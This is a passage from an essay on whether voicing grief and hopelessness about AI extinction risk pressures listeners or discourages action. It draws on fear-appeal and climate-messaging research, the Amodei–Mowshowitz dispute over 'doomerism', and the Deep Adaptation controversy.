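Deference can work in a similar way. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it for the sake of their relationship. A doctoral student might abandon a promising project for the same reason if her grieving supervisor called it pointless. It is often sensible to defer to an expert because she knows more, but not because she is upset. A student who gives way to an upset expert may not know whether she is responding to the expert's knowledge or to her distress.

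Strong feeling also narrows what people consider. Noggle borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that an emotion limits a person's "set of live options." This is useful when a tornado is coming, but much less so when a speaker in tears tells a nurse that she can either quit her job to work on alignment or help kill her own children. If the nurse is frightened enough, she may forget that she could also write to her senator, donate, or read the counterarguments before acting. A despairing speaker may go further and dismiss every remedy, including those she has proposed herself. She hardly looks manipulative because she asks for nothing, but her listeners may stop looking for anything worth trying.

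### Gloom as a sign of seriousness

In a group that already worries about AI, gloom can earn respect. One LessWrong commenter described friends who announced the end of the world whenever a new model came out. Each implied that they worried more than the others because they were smarter and better at recognizing the danger. Another commenter had brooded over AI strategy as an escape, and would have been scared to stop because they relied so much on being the sort of person who did it to feel socially secure.

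In a group where everyone else puts the chance of extinction at 80%, a member who says 30% may seem not to have faced the facts, while one who says 95% looks brave. Members then hear one another's estimates and take the agreement as confirmation. But if ten people have picked up their gloom from one another, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

*Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* (Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues, 2015) found that each additional angry member made a dissenter feel more rejected. Dissenters who felt rejected tended to conform less, unless they wanted the group to accept them again and the group could see whether they had conformed. The experiments studied anger, and a grieving group may treat dissenters more gently. But both conditions plausibly hold for a 23-year-old who wants a job in AI safety and posts her p(doom) under her own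 name. A tenured skeptic needs nothing from the group, and may react to the gloom by becoming more optimistic than the evidence supports.

None of this shows how common the pressure is. Even at MIRI, some researchers were much less gloomy than Yudkowsky. In other places the pressure is against voicing despair, and an engineer who mentions extinction at a product meeting may look like a crank. A group could check for pressure by collecting anonymous estimates of the risk before anyone spoke, then comparing them with what members said aloud.

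### "Here's the Exit"

Three years before he proposed 2028 as a time for people to reconsider their focus on doom, Valentine posted a more personal criticism on LessWrong, "Here's the Exit," which was partly about himself. He recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everything had felt epic, that even how people handled garbage at rationality workshops had seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive, and that he had to break down before he could stop.

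Valentine compared doom talk to an addiction, in which somebody thinks about AI to distract himself from a pain he can't bear to feel. The pain returns because he isn't addressing its cause, so he thinks harder. Valentine offered a test. If your body is preparing for an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't perceiving reality accurately. He advised people to notice the fear in the body, kindly and a little at a time, and to get "sober" before trying to help with AI. He insisted that he wasn't denying the risk.

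One critic answered the test with a hypothetical case. A man in a locked room will die of thirst in a few days, and the door has a five-digit combination. At one combination a second, he needs nearly 28 hours to try them all, so he should get started even though no particular minute is decisive. Someone replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help him work through the numbers. The reply is a good defense of Valentine's advice about panic, but it applies less to grief, which doesn't prepare anyone to run or fight.

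Others objected that Valentine was generalizing from himself to everyone. At least two readers said their inner lives were nothing like what he described, and one of them added that AI was still likely to wipe out humanity. Another would have valued the essay if it had said that *some* people's terror comes from pain unrelated to AI. A fourth thought that people still sorting out their emotions had done almost all the good and important work in history. Valentine answered that he wasn't telling people to heal every trauma first, but that he saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk without dealing with the one he described.

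The essay also put pressure on its readers. Valentine anticipated that they would ask about the real AI problem, and told them that their need for an answer came from the addiction. Readers can't easily disagree with someone who treats their disagreement as a symptom, just as listeners can't easily disagree with a speaker who says that dry-eyed people haven't understood. One reader who shared much of his approach stopped reading because the essay made them feel awful and helpless, and said that it taught people the same self-distrust it argued against.

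Still, several readers recognized themselves in Valentine's description. The commenter who had brooded over AI as an escape said that learning to stop had been a key step toward making progress on the problem. Valentine was probably right about some people, and a group whose members treat one another's distress as information about AI would do well to listen to him. But no one can tell from a frightened person's history whether the danger is real, since someone whose dread began with a bad childhood may still have an excellent argument about AI.

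### The weeping researcher

Suppose a researcher giving a guest lecture to doctoral students in their mid-twenties tells them that they will probably not grow old, and begins to cry. She believes what she says, putting the chance at 70%, though she doesn't tell them the figure. She hadn't planned to cry, and she asks them for nothing. By Noggle's test, she hasn't manipulated them. But the hour ends before anyone can respond, and the students have good reason to be kind to her, so she has put some pressure on them, and it seems fair to call her careless.

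If she adds that 70% is her own estimate and that most AI safety specialists give a lower one, she meets most of the requirements of honest testimony. This does less to reduce the pressure, because the students may well remember her crying better than the number, but a skeptical student at least learns that most specialists also think her estimate is too high.

Adding half an hour for questions to the original lecture relieves more of the pressure, provided that the students use the time. Since compassion makes people less frank to someone's face, the lecturer could let them write their questions on unsigned cards, or ask a colleague who disagrees with her to speak first. If she cries again at the first objection and says she wishes she could believe it, she adds to the pressure, because everyone has now seen how an objection affects her.

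A request for money counts against her more heavily, especially if the money goes to her own institute. *The social impact of emotional tears* reports that visible tears make people more willing to help, partly because they feel more connected to the person crying. The request may do little to put students on their guard. In *The honesty behind tears* (2025), Wróbel, Zickfeld and Ciesielski showed nearly 3,500 people in five countries portraits of people with and without tears. Settings that suggested manipulation lowered ratings of honesty only slightly. A student who gives $50 he had meant to keep for rent may regret it by evening. If she counted on her tears to get the money, she manipulated him. On Baron's view, she may have done so even if she never thought about the effect of her tears.

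Asking the students to change careers demands much more of them, but they can't do it before the hour ends, so they have time to recover. She would remove that protection if she passed round a pledge and wanted signatures before they left. She could strengthen it by telling them to wait a month and talk to someone who thinks she is wrong. One advantage of making a request is that the students go home knowing of something they could do.

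If the students are twelve, the lecture is very hard to defend, even if she includes the figures and the questions and makes no request. Children can't easily check her claim or walk out of a classroom, and most have less control over their fear than a doctoral student has. Adults may also have special duties toward minors. If she is teaching an evening class of seventy-year-olds, her grief would have to be for their grandchildren, since the class have already grown old. They are free to leave, though some might find the guilt harder to get over than the doctoral students would.

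### What a calm voice conveys

People who defend showing grief can argue that the researcher didn't need to wait until she could speak without crying, because a flat tone also misleads, by suggesting that little is at stake. Noggle's test gives them some support. If she thinks the students ought to be sad and afraid, and keeps her voice flat to prevent that, she is trying to make their feelings fall short of what she herself thinks right. She isn't doing this if she stays calm because she expects them to reason better that way.

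Observers can read calm as indifference. In *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments*, participants gave wrongdoers with a neutral expression an average score of 3.5 for moral sense, compared with 6.3 for those who looked sad. Researchers who help build the technology they fear are in a slightly similar position, and a listener who hears one calmly mention human extinction may decide that he doesn't mean it or doesn't care. But the participants were judging a person's character, not the size of a danger, so the study is only indirect evidence that a flat tone makes the danger seem small.

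A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, has more direct evidence, though from one person. Its author was "freaked out" in 2022 by Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect doom and found it intellectually convincing, but it "didn't feel that real" and they did little about it. Later, a more measured account, in which AI would mainly disrupt the economy, seemed more convincing. An incident involving OpenAI, the AI platform Hugging Face and a "swarm" finally made extinction feel plausible. The measured account may have made the stakes seem lower, but its forecast was also different, so tone may not have been the reason. Yudkowsky's alarming list hadn't made the danger feel real either.

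People also make allowances for a speaker's calm when they know the reason for it. When a pilot calmly announces that an engine has failed, passengers don't think he is indifferent to crashing, because they know pilots try to sound calm. AI researchers aren't known for this, so a calm one may have to say what she feels. She could tell the students that the forecast frightens her and that she is keeping her voice steady so they feel free to argue.

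## Do hopeless messages move people to act or to give up?

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Little of that research concerns hopelessness, and hardly any concerns AI, but it helps explain why the same danger can lead some people to act and others to avoid hearing about it.

### Threat and efficacy

The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the danger is and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial or remote, she stops paying attention. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges whether anything would help (response efficacy) and whether she is able to do it (self-efficacy).

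If she thinks she can do something useful, she tries to control the danger; otherwise, she tries to control her fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* says that people control a danger by looking for information or planning to get vaccinated, and control their fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing it down.

A leaflet about breast cancer can vary both parts of the threat, how likely the disease is to affect the reader and how bad it is. It can say that one woman in fourteen gets the disease, or add that the reader runs that risk herself. It can emphasize the deaths or how often doctors cure tumors they catch early. Someone who warns of human extinction has less to vary, because the outcome could hardly be worse and would include everyone who hears the warning. She can still argue about how likely it is, but beyond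 that she mostly has efficacy to work with. Efficacy is the hardest part of a warning about AI, because one person can't sign a treaty alone the way a woman can book her own screening.

A person who dismisses AI risk as hype may be controlling their fear, as the model describes, or may have heard the argument and thought it was bad. The two reactions look the same from outside, so a researcher would have to measure fear to tell them apart.

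### What fear-appeal experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who got a more frightening message with people who got a less frightening one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The more frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the typical person who got one ended up more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

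In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (an effect of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide, but the result is no reason to frighten an already worried audience further. The effect also varied with the recommended action, averaging 0.43 for things people do once, such as getting a vaccine, and 0.21 for things they must keep doing. Signing a petition about AI is a one-time action, while changing careers takes continued effort.

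Researchers disagree about whether a frightening message that offers no remedy backfires or just works less well. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that it works less well. Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would help, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without that assurance still had an effect of 0.21, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry on fear in health communication, concludes from meta-analyses that fear appeals work only when people perceive high efficacy. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses.

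Part of the disagreement is probably about what "no efficacy" means. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung with no advice underneath isn't hopeless, because he already knows that quitting would help. *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) therefore treats messages without efficacy information as a baseline and puts messages that cast doubt on the remedy, or on a person's ability to use it, in a separate category. "Nobody is going to solve alignment" belongs in that separate category. The 2015 analysis recorded only whether a message included an efficacy statement, so it could have counted both kinds as having none.

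In three of the experiments in the 2015 analysis, a frightening message worked better when efficacy was high, but the results differ on whether it makes people do less than they otherwise would when efficacy is low. In Self and Rogers (1990), the frightening message lowered people's intentions to act by 0.55 standard deviations at low efficacy and raised them by 0.64 at high efficacy. The drop looks like a real backfire, but each comparison had only 42 people. Wong and Cappella (2009), with nearly 280 people in each comparison, found no effect at low efficacy (−0.01) and a large one at high efficacy (0.81). In Chu (1966), which measured behavior, the frightening message helped even at low efficacy (0.36) and helped much more at high efficacy (1.71).

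Little of this research measured what people felt or did, which also matters when applying the results to AI. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis included a measure of fear. For the rest, researchers measured the effects of frightening messages and inferred that fear caused them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser degree, intentions. Only one of the 54 studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

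### Gloom, hope and letters from 2050

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because no one can prevent it alone and many people suspect it is too late. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

The researchers called one of the eleven "doom and gloom" messaging. Participants read that if they feared mainly for polar bears and coastlines, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" within a young adult's lifetime. They rated their feelings before and after reading it, including how hopeful, scared, angry, guilty and helpless they felt.

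The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. But the information they agreed to share was a practical tip, that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals is easy and could cut food-related emissions by 60%. These readers had just been frightened and were sharing a way to respond, which is roughly what Witte's model predicts of people who still think they can act.

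The researchers also ran a test that took more effort than sharing a post. They offered to plant a tree for each page of a tedious task that a participant completed, up to eight trees. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out the ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the gloomy message earned fewer trees than the control group.

The drop in tree planting is weaker evidence against doom talk than it looks. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey may not want to spend more on a chore. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055 also reduced planting, though that exercise was hardly gloomy, since it asked people to describe what they were doing to protect the planet. When the researchers adjusted for time, some negative effects remained,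 and five of the other exercises increased planting. They mention learned helplessness as one of several possible explanations.

The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it. An exercise on successful collective action increased support among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. It described how countries had acted together to restore the ozone layer and how local protests had led Midwestern governors to build charging stations. This exercise was about the closest the tournament came to testing an efficacy message for a problem nobody can solve alone.

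Cheerful messages can also fail to move people to act. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016) that focusing on progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to reduce them further. A person can be hopeful because she thinks the problem is going away, which gives her a reason to relax, or because she thinks her effort would help. A speaker who tells an audience that AI companies are hiring many safety researchers may mean to encourage the second kind of hope but encourage the first.

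Strong feeling doesn't reliably produce action either. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, ran an experiment on American parents with a child of 15 or younger. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. A control group read a dry policy document. A second group read letters an AI system had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. The third group gave their child's name, age and location, and read letters in the voice of that child as an adult.

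Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned about future generations. Neither detectably changed support for a package of climate policies, where the differences were 0.05 points or less. Parents who had read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but chance could easily explain that difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a small drop to a rise of about ten points. A letter from a parent's own child was no more effective than a letter from a stranger.

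The researchers analyzed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. These included 659 in the control group but only 480 in the group that heard from their own child. If the parents who stopped reading were the ones the letters upset most, the comparison leaves out some of the people who matter most here. The letters also seem to have made the good future feel less likely, so they may have raised the parents' concern while lowering their hope, and the two changes could have canceled out. That is a guess, but it would fit both the model and the disappointing result.

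### What people do after hearing about AI

There is little direct evidence on AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares presented the case from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

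The jump in the median overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and a fairly small number of them changing their answers moved the median a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

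The roughly 180 attendees were self-selected, and nobody surveyed a similar group who had not attended. Some may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Attendees were asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their answers estimate *b* in the earlier formula, the risk without a firm response, rather than p(doom). Someone could leave with both a higher *b* and more hope if the talk had persuaded her that governments could still act. The survey included no questions about hope or what people planned to do.

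Another fear about extinction warnings is that they crowd out concern about harms AI is already causing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators have limited time for hearings, so they may still neglect present harms, and a survey experiment can't settle whether they do.

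Polls show that many people hold bleak beliefs about AI. In a Yahoo survey that YouGov conducted in October 2025, 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control (Android Central, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*). But 60% also thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% must have called both this and the destruction of humanity likely. They may expect both, but it seems more plausible that people choose "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

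SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that the belief that AI could destroy humanity has produced almost no action. It cites a POLITICO poll from the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in which 17% of Americans said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity someday and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. It contrasts these figures with a London protest that drew about 300 people and was, according to its organizers, the largest ever on AI safety. But the protest took place in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. The article also appeared only five weeks after the resignation, which left little time for a political movement to form.

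Even if people have done little, despair is only one possible reason. They may not mean what they tell pollsters, may expect somebody else to act, or may never have heard of anything they could do. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to carry on. People don't usually favor a pause they consider useless, so many of the worried respondents probably still think something would help. The totals don't show whether this includes the 17% who were almost certain of doom.

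None of these studies separates despair from fear. The gloomy climate message evoked several emotions at once, the letters described both a good future and a bad one, and the AI studies measured beliefs and worries. The fear-appeal experiments that varied efficacy come closest, but a person who doubts one recommended remedy hasn't necessarily lost hope.

A better experiment would give everyone the same forecast, say a 10% risk of extinction, and vary only what came next. One group would read that a treaty could cut the risk to 2%, another that no treaty or research could reduce it, and a third would read nothing more. The researchers would measure fear and hope separately, and a month later would ask everyone to spend an hour on something tedious, such as calling a senator's office. If the second group was no more afraid than the others but made fewer calls, that would be good evidence that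 hopelessness makes people give up. The researchers would have to decide whether it was acceptable to tell people that nothing could reduce the risk, and how to undo the message's effects afterward.

### Amodei and Mowshowitz on self-fulfilling doom

People have made confident claims without evidence from such an experiment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei urged readers to avoid "doomerism." He used the term for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief," and also for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way.

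Amodei argues that the belief is false. Pessimists say that an AI system trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek power. Amodei replies that this treats a loose conceptual argument as proof. He says his company's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still thinks AI systems could turn against people and that this is hard to prevent, but he believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

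He says much less about why the belief would fulfill itself. He describes damage from a backlash among people who never believed in doom, rather than the more obvious possibility that believers stop trying. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used off-putting language, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The resulting backlash polarized the issue and left it gridlocked.

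The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Amodei in a long review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He called "doomerism" a slur, or at best a personal attack, and "quasi-religious" a way to discredit anyone more worried than Amodei. He also thought Amodei had misdescribed the pessimists' argument, which doesn't require an AI with a single goal, since power is useful to a system with a hundred goals. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake. He added that people had begun to treat still being alive as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

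Mowshowitz conceded that his side had made some mistakes, including the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. But he considered most people who warn about AI extraordinarily restrained, and said that at some point restraint keeps a warning from being heard. His example was Amodei's phrase "autonomy risks," which sounds much milder than "everyone dies."

Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz has data on what caused the backlash. The climate tournament is a little evidence for Amodei, since gloomy messages reduced policy support among doubters. The reach of Coxon's blunt thread is some evidence for Mowshowitz, but neither Coxon nor Mowshowitz says that doom is inevitable. Mowshowitz writes that if AI systems don't get out of control, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening." So he mostly defends speaking plainly about a danger that people can still avert, and he largely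 leaves Amodei's criticism of belief in certain doom unanswered.

### When a warning changes the odds

A small model helps to show when that charge would be right. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people could do useful work on AI risk and that 200 of them are doing it. If *n* people are at work,

risk of extinction = 80% − 70% × (*n* / 1,000).

The risk is 80% if none of the 1,000 people work, 66% if 200 do, and 10% if all do. Suppose they all hear a forecast and believe it.

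| What they hear | Workers who quit | Others who join | At work afterward | Risk afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 0 | 200 | 66% |
| "There is almost no risk." | 150 | 0 | 50 | 76.5% |
| "The risk is 80%, and your work would reduce it." | 0 | 500 | 700 | 31% |
| "The risk is 80%, and nothing would reduce it." | 160 | 40 | 80 | 74.4% |

In this example, the hopeless forecast partly fulfills itself by raising the risk from 66% toward the 80% it predicted. The forecast with a remedy defeats itself by lowering the risk to 31%. The reassuring forecast also defeats itself, but by raising the risk, and it does slightly more harm than the hopeless one. Amodei's charge could therefore apply in reverse to anyone who reassures the public without good reason.

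A forecaster can look foolish if her warning leads people to prevent what she predicted. If she puts the risk of extinction at 80%, and 700 people then work to prevent it and humanity survives, somebody will bring up the 80%. She can avoid this by saying that the risk is 80% if nobody works on the problem and 31% if 700 people do, which stays correct however many people listen to her.

The effect of a bleak speech depends heavily on who is in the audience, so one that does some good on a popular podcast could do harm at an alignment conference. Suppose the speech makes a fraction *g* of the people already working on the problem quit and moves a fraction *r* of the others to start. With 200 workers and 800 others, the number of workers rises if 800*r* > 200*g*, or *r* > *g*/4. If 30% of the workers quit, the speaker needs to recruit only 7.5% of the others to replace them. With 800 workers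 and 200 others, the number rises only if *r* > 4*g*. If 30% of the workers quit, she would have to recruit 120% of the others, which is impossible.

The model also counts all workers equally, but losing the discouraged alignment researcher whom Jeffrey Ladish described might outweigh gaining a good many new volunteers. Yudkowsky meant his dignity points to keep such people working. No experiment supports the table's figures for quitting, and the fear-appeal research gives some reason to think they are too high.

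Under a different formula, in which the risk is 80% however many people work to reduce it, belief in near-certain doom reduces effort but not the chance of survival, so it isn't self-fulfilling. A convinced pessimist thinks this is the real situation, so telling her that her belief is self-fulfilling won't persuade her. Amodei has to show her that effort would help, which would give her a reason to change her mind whether or not her pessimism spreads to other people.

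Effort could also make things worse. If people alarmed by a warning respond by trying to build the dangerous technology more carefully, the risk may rise as *n* does. The warning would then help bring about what it predicts through people who acted on it, without any despair.

Beliefs about other people can have a stronger effect than beliefs about AI. For example, five AI companies might each be willing to slow down only if they expect at least three of the others to do the same. If they all expect their rivals to race, they will all race, but if they all expect the others to slow down, they will all slow down. Their expectations prove correct in both cases, and the probability they assign to extinction could be the same.

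Amodei himself expressed a belief of this kind in his January essay. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he dismissed stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, as untenable. Eight months later he published his call to slow the pace. SmarterArticles reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each publicly endorsed the call, and that Altman promised to match the first of Anthropic's commitments. Endorsing the call is easy, and each of them may still be waiting to see whether the others slow down first.

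## Can shared mourning help people act?

People in experiments on frightening messages usually read them alone. In the late 1970s, three American activists, Joanna Macy, Chellis Glendinning and Fran Peavey, came to think that talking in groups about their dread of nuclear war made people readier to act. *From Despair to Empowerment*, a history by the Work That Reconnects network, which continues Macy's work, describes how the three turned this idea into a workshop. Many thousands of people took part in the early 1980s, and in 1983 Macy published a handbook for workshop leaders.

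### Despair work

Macy thought that many people who seemed indifferent to nuclear war had gone numb. Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025) reports that she called this "psychic numbing," a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had already used for Hiroshima survivors. Tricycle's *Greatest Danger* sets out the theory that people hide their despair about the world because voicing it is taboo, that hiding it dulls their other feelings too, and that numbness makes them worse at taking in information and responding to it.

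Witte's model suggests showing people who avoid a frightening subject that they can do something useful about it. Macy thought they might need to grieve first, with others and without being told to stay cheerful, because until then they would hardly take in the advice.

Joanna Macy's website lists the four stages of the workshop as leaders run it today. The workshop starts with gratitude, and participants might tell a partner what they love about being alive. Next they honor their pain for the world. In one exercise, the Truth Mandala, people sit in a circle around four objects and pick one up when they want to speak: a stone for fear, dead leaves for sorrow, a stick for anger, or an empty bowl for a sense of lack. Tricycle's *Working with Our Despair for the World* explains that Macy's approach treats all these feelings as normal and healthy, so nobody tries to cure them.

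The third stage is "seeing with new eyes." In 1985, Macy and John Seed devised the Council of All Beings, a ritual in which each person speaks for an animal, a plant or a river. Finally, the participants "go forth" by deciding what to do next and who could help.

The network's history says that sharing despair "ignited" people's power to act, but it gives no measurements. The workshops' popularity shows that many activists wanted them, but not that they worked, since anyone who spends a weekend talking about nuclear war probably cares about it already. Even if participants did more afterward, the grieving may not have been the reason. Someone who went home with a plan and six new friends might have been just as active without it. To find out, organizers could randomly assign applicants to the full workshop or to a version that replaces the second stage with a lecture on arms control, then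 count the actions each group had taken three months later.

Research on bereavement gives some reason for caution. In 1991 the psychologists Margaret and Wolfgang Stroebe reported a two-year study of 30 widows and 30 widowers that tested the common belief that people must work through a loss to recover from it. Widowers who confronted their grief adjusted better, but widows who avoided theirs were no more depressed than widows who didn't. The study was small and measured depression, not activism. Still, the result makes it unlikely that hidden grief holds everybody back.

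### Ecological grief and climate funerals

In *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change-related loss* (2018), Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis made the more modest claim that grief is a natural and legitimate response to ecological loss, drawing on their research in northern Canada and the Australian Wheatbelt. In Discard Studies' *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (2018), they repeated their definition of ecological grief, which covers experienced or anticipated losses of species, ecosystems and meaningful landscapes.

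Rigolet, an Inuit community in Labrador, depends on sea ice for travel and hunting. Undark's *It’s Time to Talk About Ecological Grief* (2019) reports that people there describe fear, sadness, anger and hopelessness, and that such feelings can contribute to drug and alcohol use, domestic violence and suicide. A documentary about Rigolet raises the question of how the Inuit can be people of the sea ice if there is no more sea ice. Cunsolo calls this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that others don't openly acknowledge. There is no custom for mourning the loss of ice like the funeral and meals from neighbors that follow the death of a spouse.

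Cunsolo and Ellis ended their paper by calling for "(grief) work" that people would do "individually and collectively, publicly and privately," as Mad in America quotes them. They hoped this work would widen discussion of what to do about climate change, but they didn't claim to have shown that people who mourn do more about it.

Some climate mourners have since created the missing funerals. In August 2019, about a hundred people climbed a mountain in Iceland to hold a memorial for Okjökull, a glacier that had become too thin to move under its own weight. They left a plaque for future readers, which says that Iceland's other glaciers will probably follow within 200 years and that "we know what is happening and what needs to be done." The mourners treated one glacier as dead and the rest as worth saving, so in O'Leary's terms they put a tragic event in a comic frame.

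The British protest movement Extinction Rebellion used funerals more loosely. In November 2018 its members carried a coffin marked "Our Future" through London, and in October 2019 thousands joined a funeral procession along Oxford Street. Unlike mourners at a real burial, they were demanding that the government save what they were mourning. These processions can't show whether mourning leads to action, because the marchers were already activists and were taking action by marching.

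### The dispute over Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability at the University of Cumbria, asked readers to grieve for their whole way of life. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) told people in sustainable business that he expected climate change to make their societies collapse in the near term. He called this inevitable, though he wrote that his paper didn't prove it. He thought a wider catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. Reviewers for an academic journal wanted major changes, and one asked him not to dishearten readers, so he published the paper through his university instead. By July 2020 people had downloaded it more than 450,000 times.

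Bendell argued that the climate was changing in non-linear ways, as melting ice and escaping methane caused further warming, and that these changes were probably beyond human control. He doubted that people would cut emissions or remove carbon from the air fast enough to avoid hunger, migration, disease and war. He thought professional environmentalists avoided this conclusion because their careers and self-respect depended on believing their work could succeed. He invited readers to let themselves grieve and then ask what they most wanted to keep, what they should give up, what older practices they could restore and whom they should make peace with.

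He defended despair as a stage that people may need to pass through. He wrote that a bereavement or a terminal diagnosis can change how someone sees herself and the world, and that giving up one hope can make room for others. He also rightly rejected an argument he often heard, that it can't be too late to stop climate change because, if it were, nobody would find the energy to keep striving.

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), writing as members of Extinction Rebellion and similar groups, answered Bendell in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They agreed that the emergency was real and that some form of collapse was plausible, but denied that it was inevitable. Bendell replied almost line by line.

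| Subject | Objection by Nicholas and colleagues | Reply by Bendell |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic ice | Ice-free summers would warm the globe by about 0.15–0.2°C, well short of the 0.4°C or so that his source implied. | He had confused ice-free summers with ice-free years. He corrected this, but said the first would lead to the second. |
| Methane | Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits emit 2–10 million tons a year, and fossil fuels about 100 million. | He had never said that a catastrophic release had begun, only that scientists couldn't rule one out. |
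| Non-linear change | It can be stoppable. Coronavirus spread exponentially until people kept apart. | This was reasonable in theory but irrelevant to natural processes on such a scale. |
| Collapse | He never defined it or explained how warming would cause it. | He agreed, said he had been new to the subject, and recommended a book. |

The last objection is the most serious. Even if Bendell was right about the ice and the methane, he needed to show how a hotter climate would make societies collapse whatever they did, and he conceded that he hadn't. The paper gave readers little they could use to check his forecast.

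The critics also made mistakes. They attacked the idea that methane and nuclear meltdowns would wipe out humanity as though Bendell took it seriously, when he had been describing what other people believed. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, Bendell (2024) quotes a note that their publisher, openDemocracy, added in October 2022 to say that he had reached a different conclusion. But Bendell was also careless about extinction. His reply to the critics says that two climate scientists gave humanity a one-in-20 chance of dying out this century, while the revised edition of his paper attributes a 20% chance, four times as high, to the same study.

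The two sides also disagreed about how the forecast affects people. Nicholas and colleagues argued that if collapse were certain, it would be senseless to protest against governments about to fall. They cited a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act or to support climate policies. That is only a correlation, and some people may call the problem unstoppable because they don't want to give up their cars. Bendell answered that many people who expect collapse join in civil disobedience, and wrote of "the power of having nothing to lose." He also cited the 2015 analysis of fear appeals, but that research mostly concerned dangers that people could avoid, so it offers little support for telling them that collapse is inevitable.

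Both sides can cite real readers' experiences. Nicholas and colleagues conceded that the paper was a relief to some readers, who had long felt a painful gap between the scale of the crisis and the feeble response to it. Bendell in effect told them they had been right. The critics also reported speculation that shared grief held his most committed supporters together. Adrian Ivakhiv made a similar point more sympathetically in *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), calling Deep Adaptation a spiritual movement whose purpose can get lost in arguments over data. But Bendell's readers also changed their life plans because of his forecast, for example by selling a house, so it matters to them whether the data are right.

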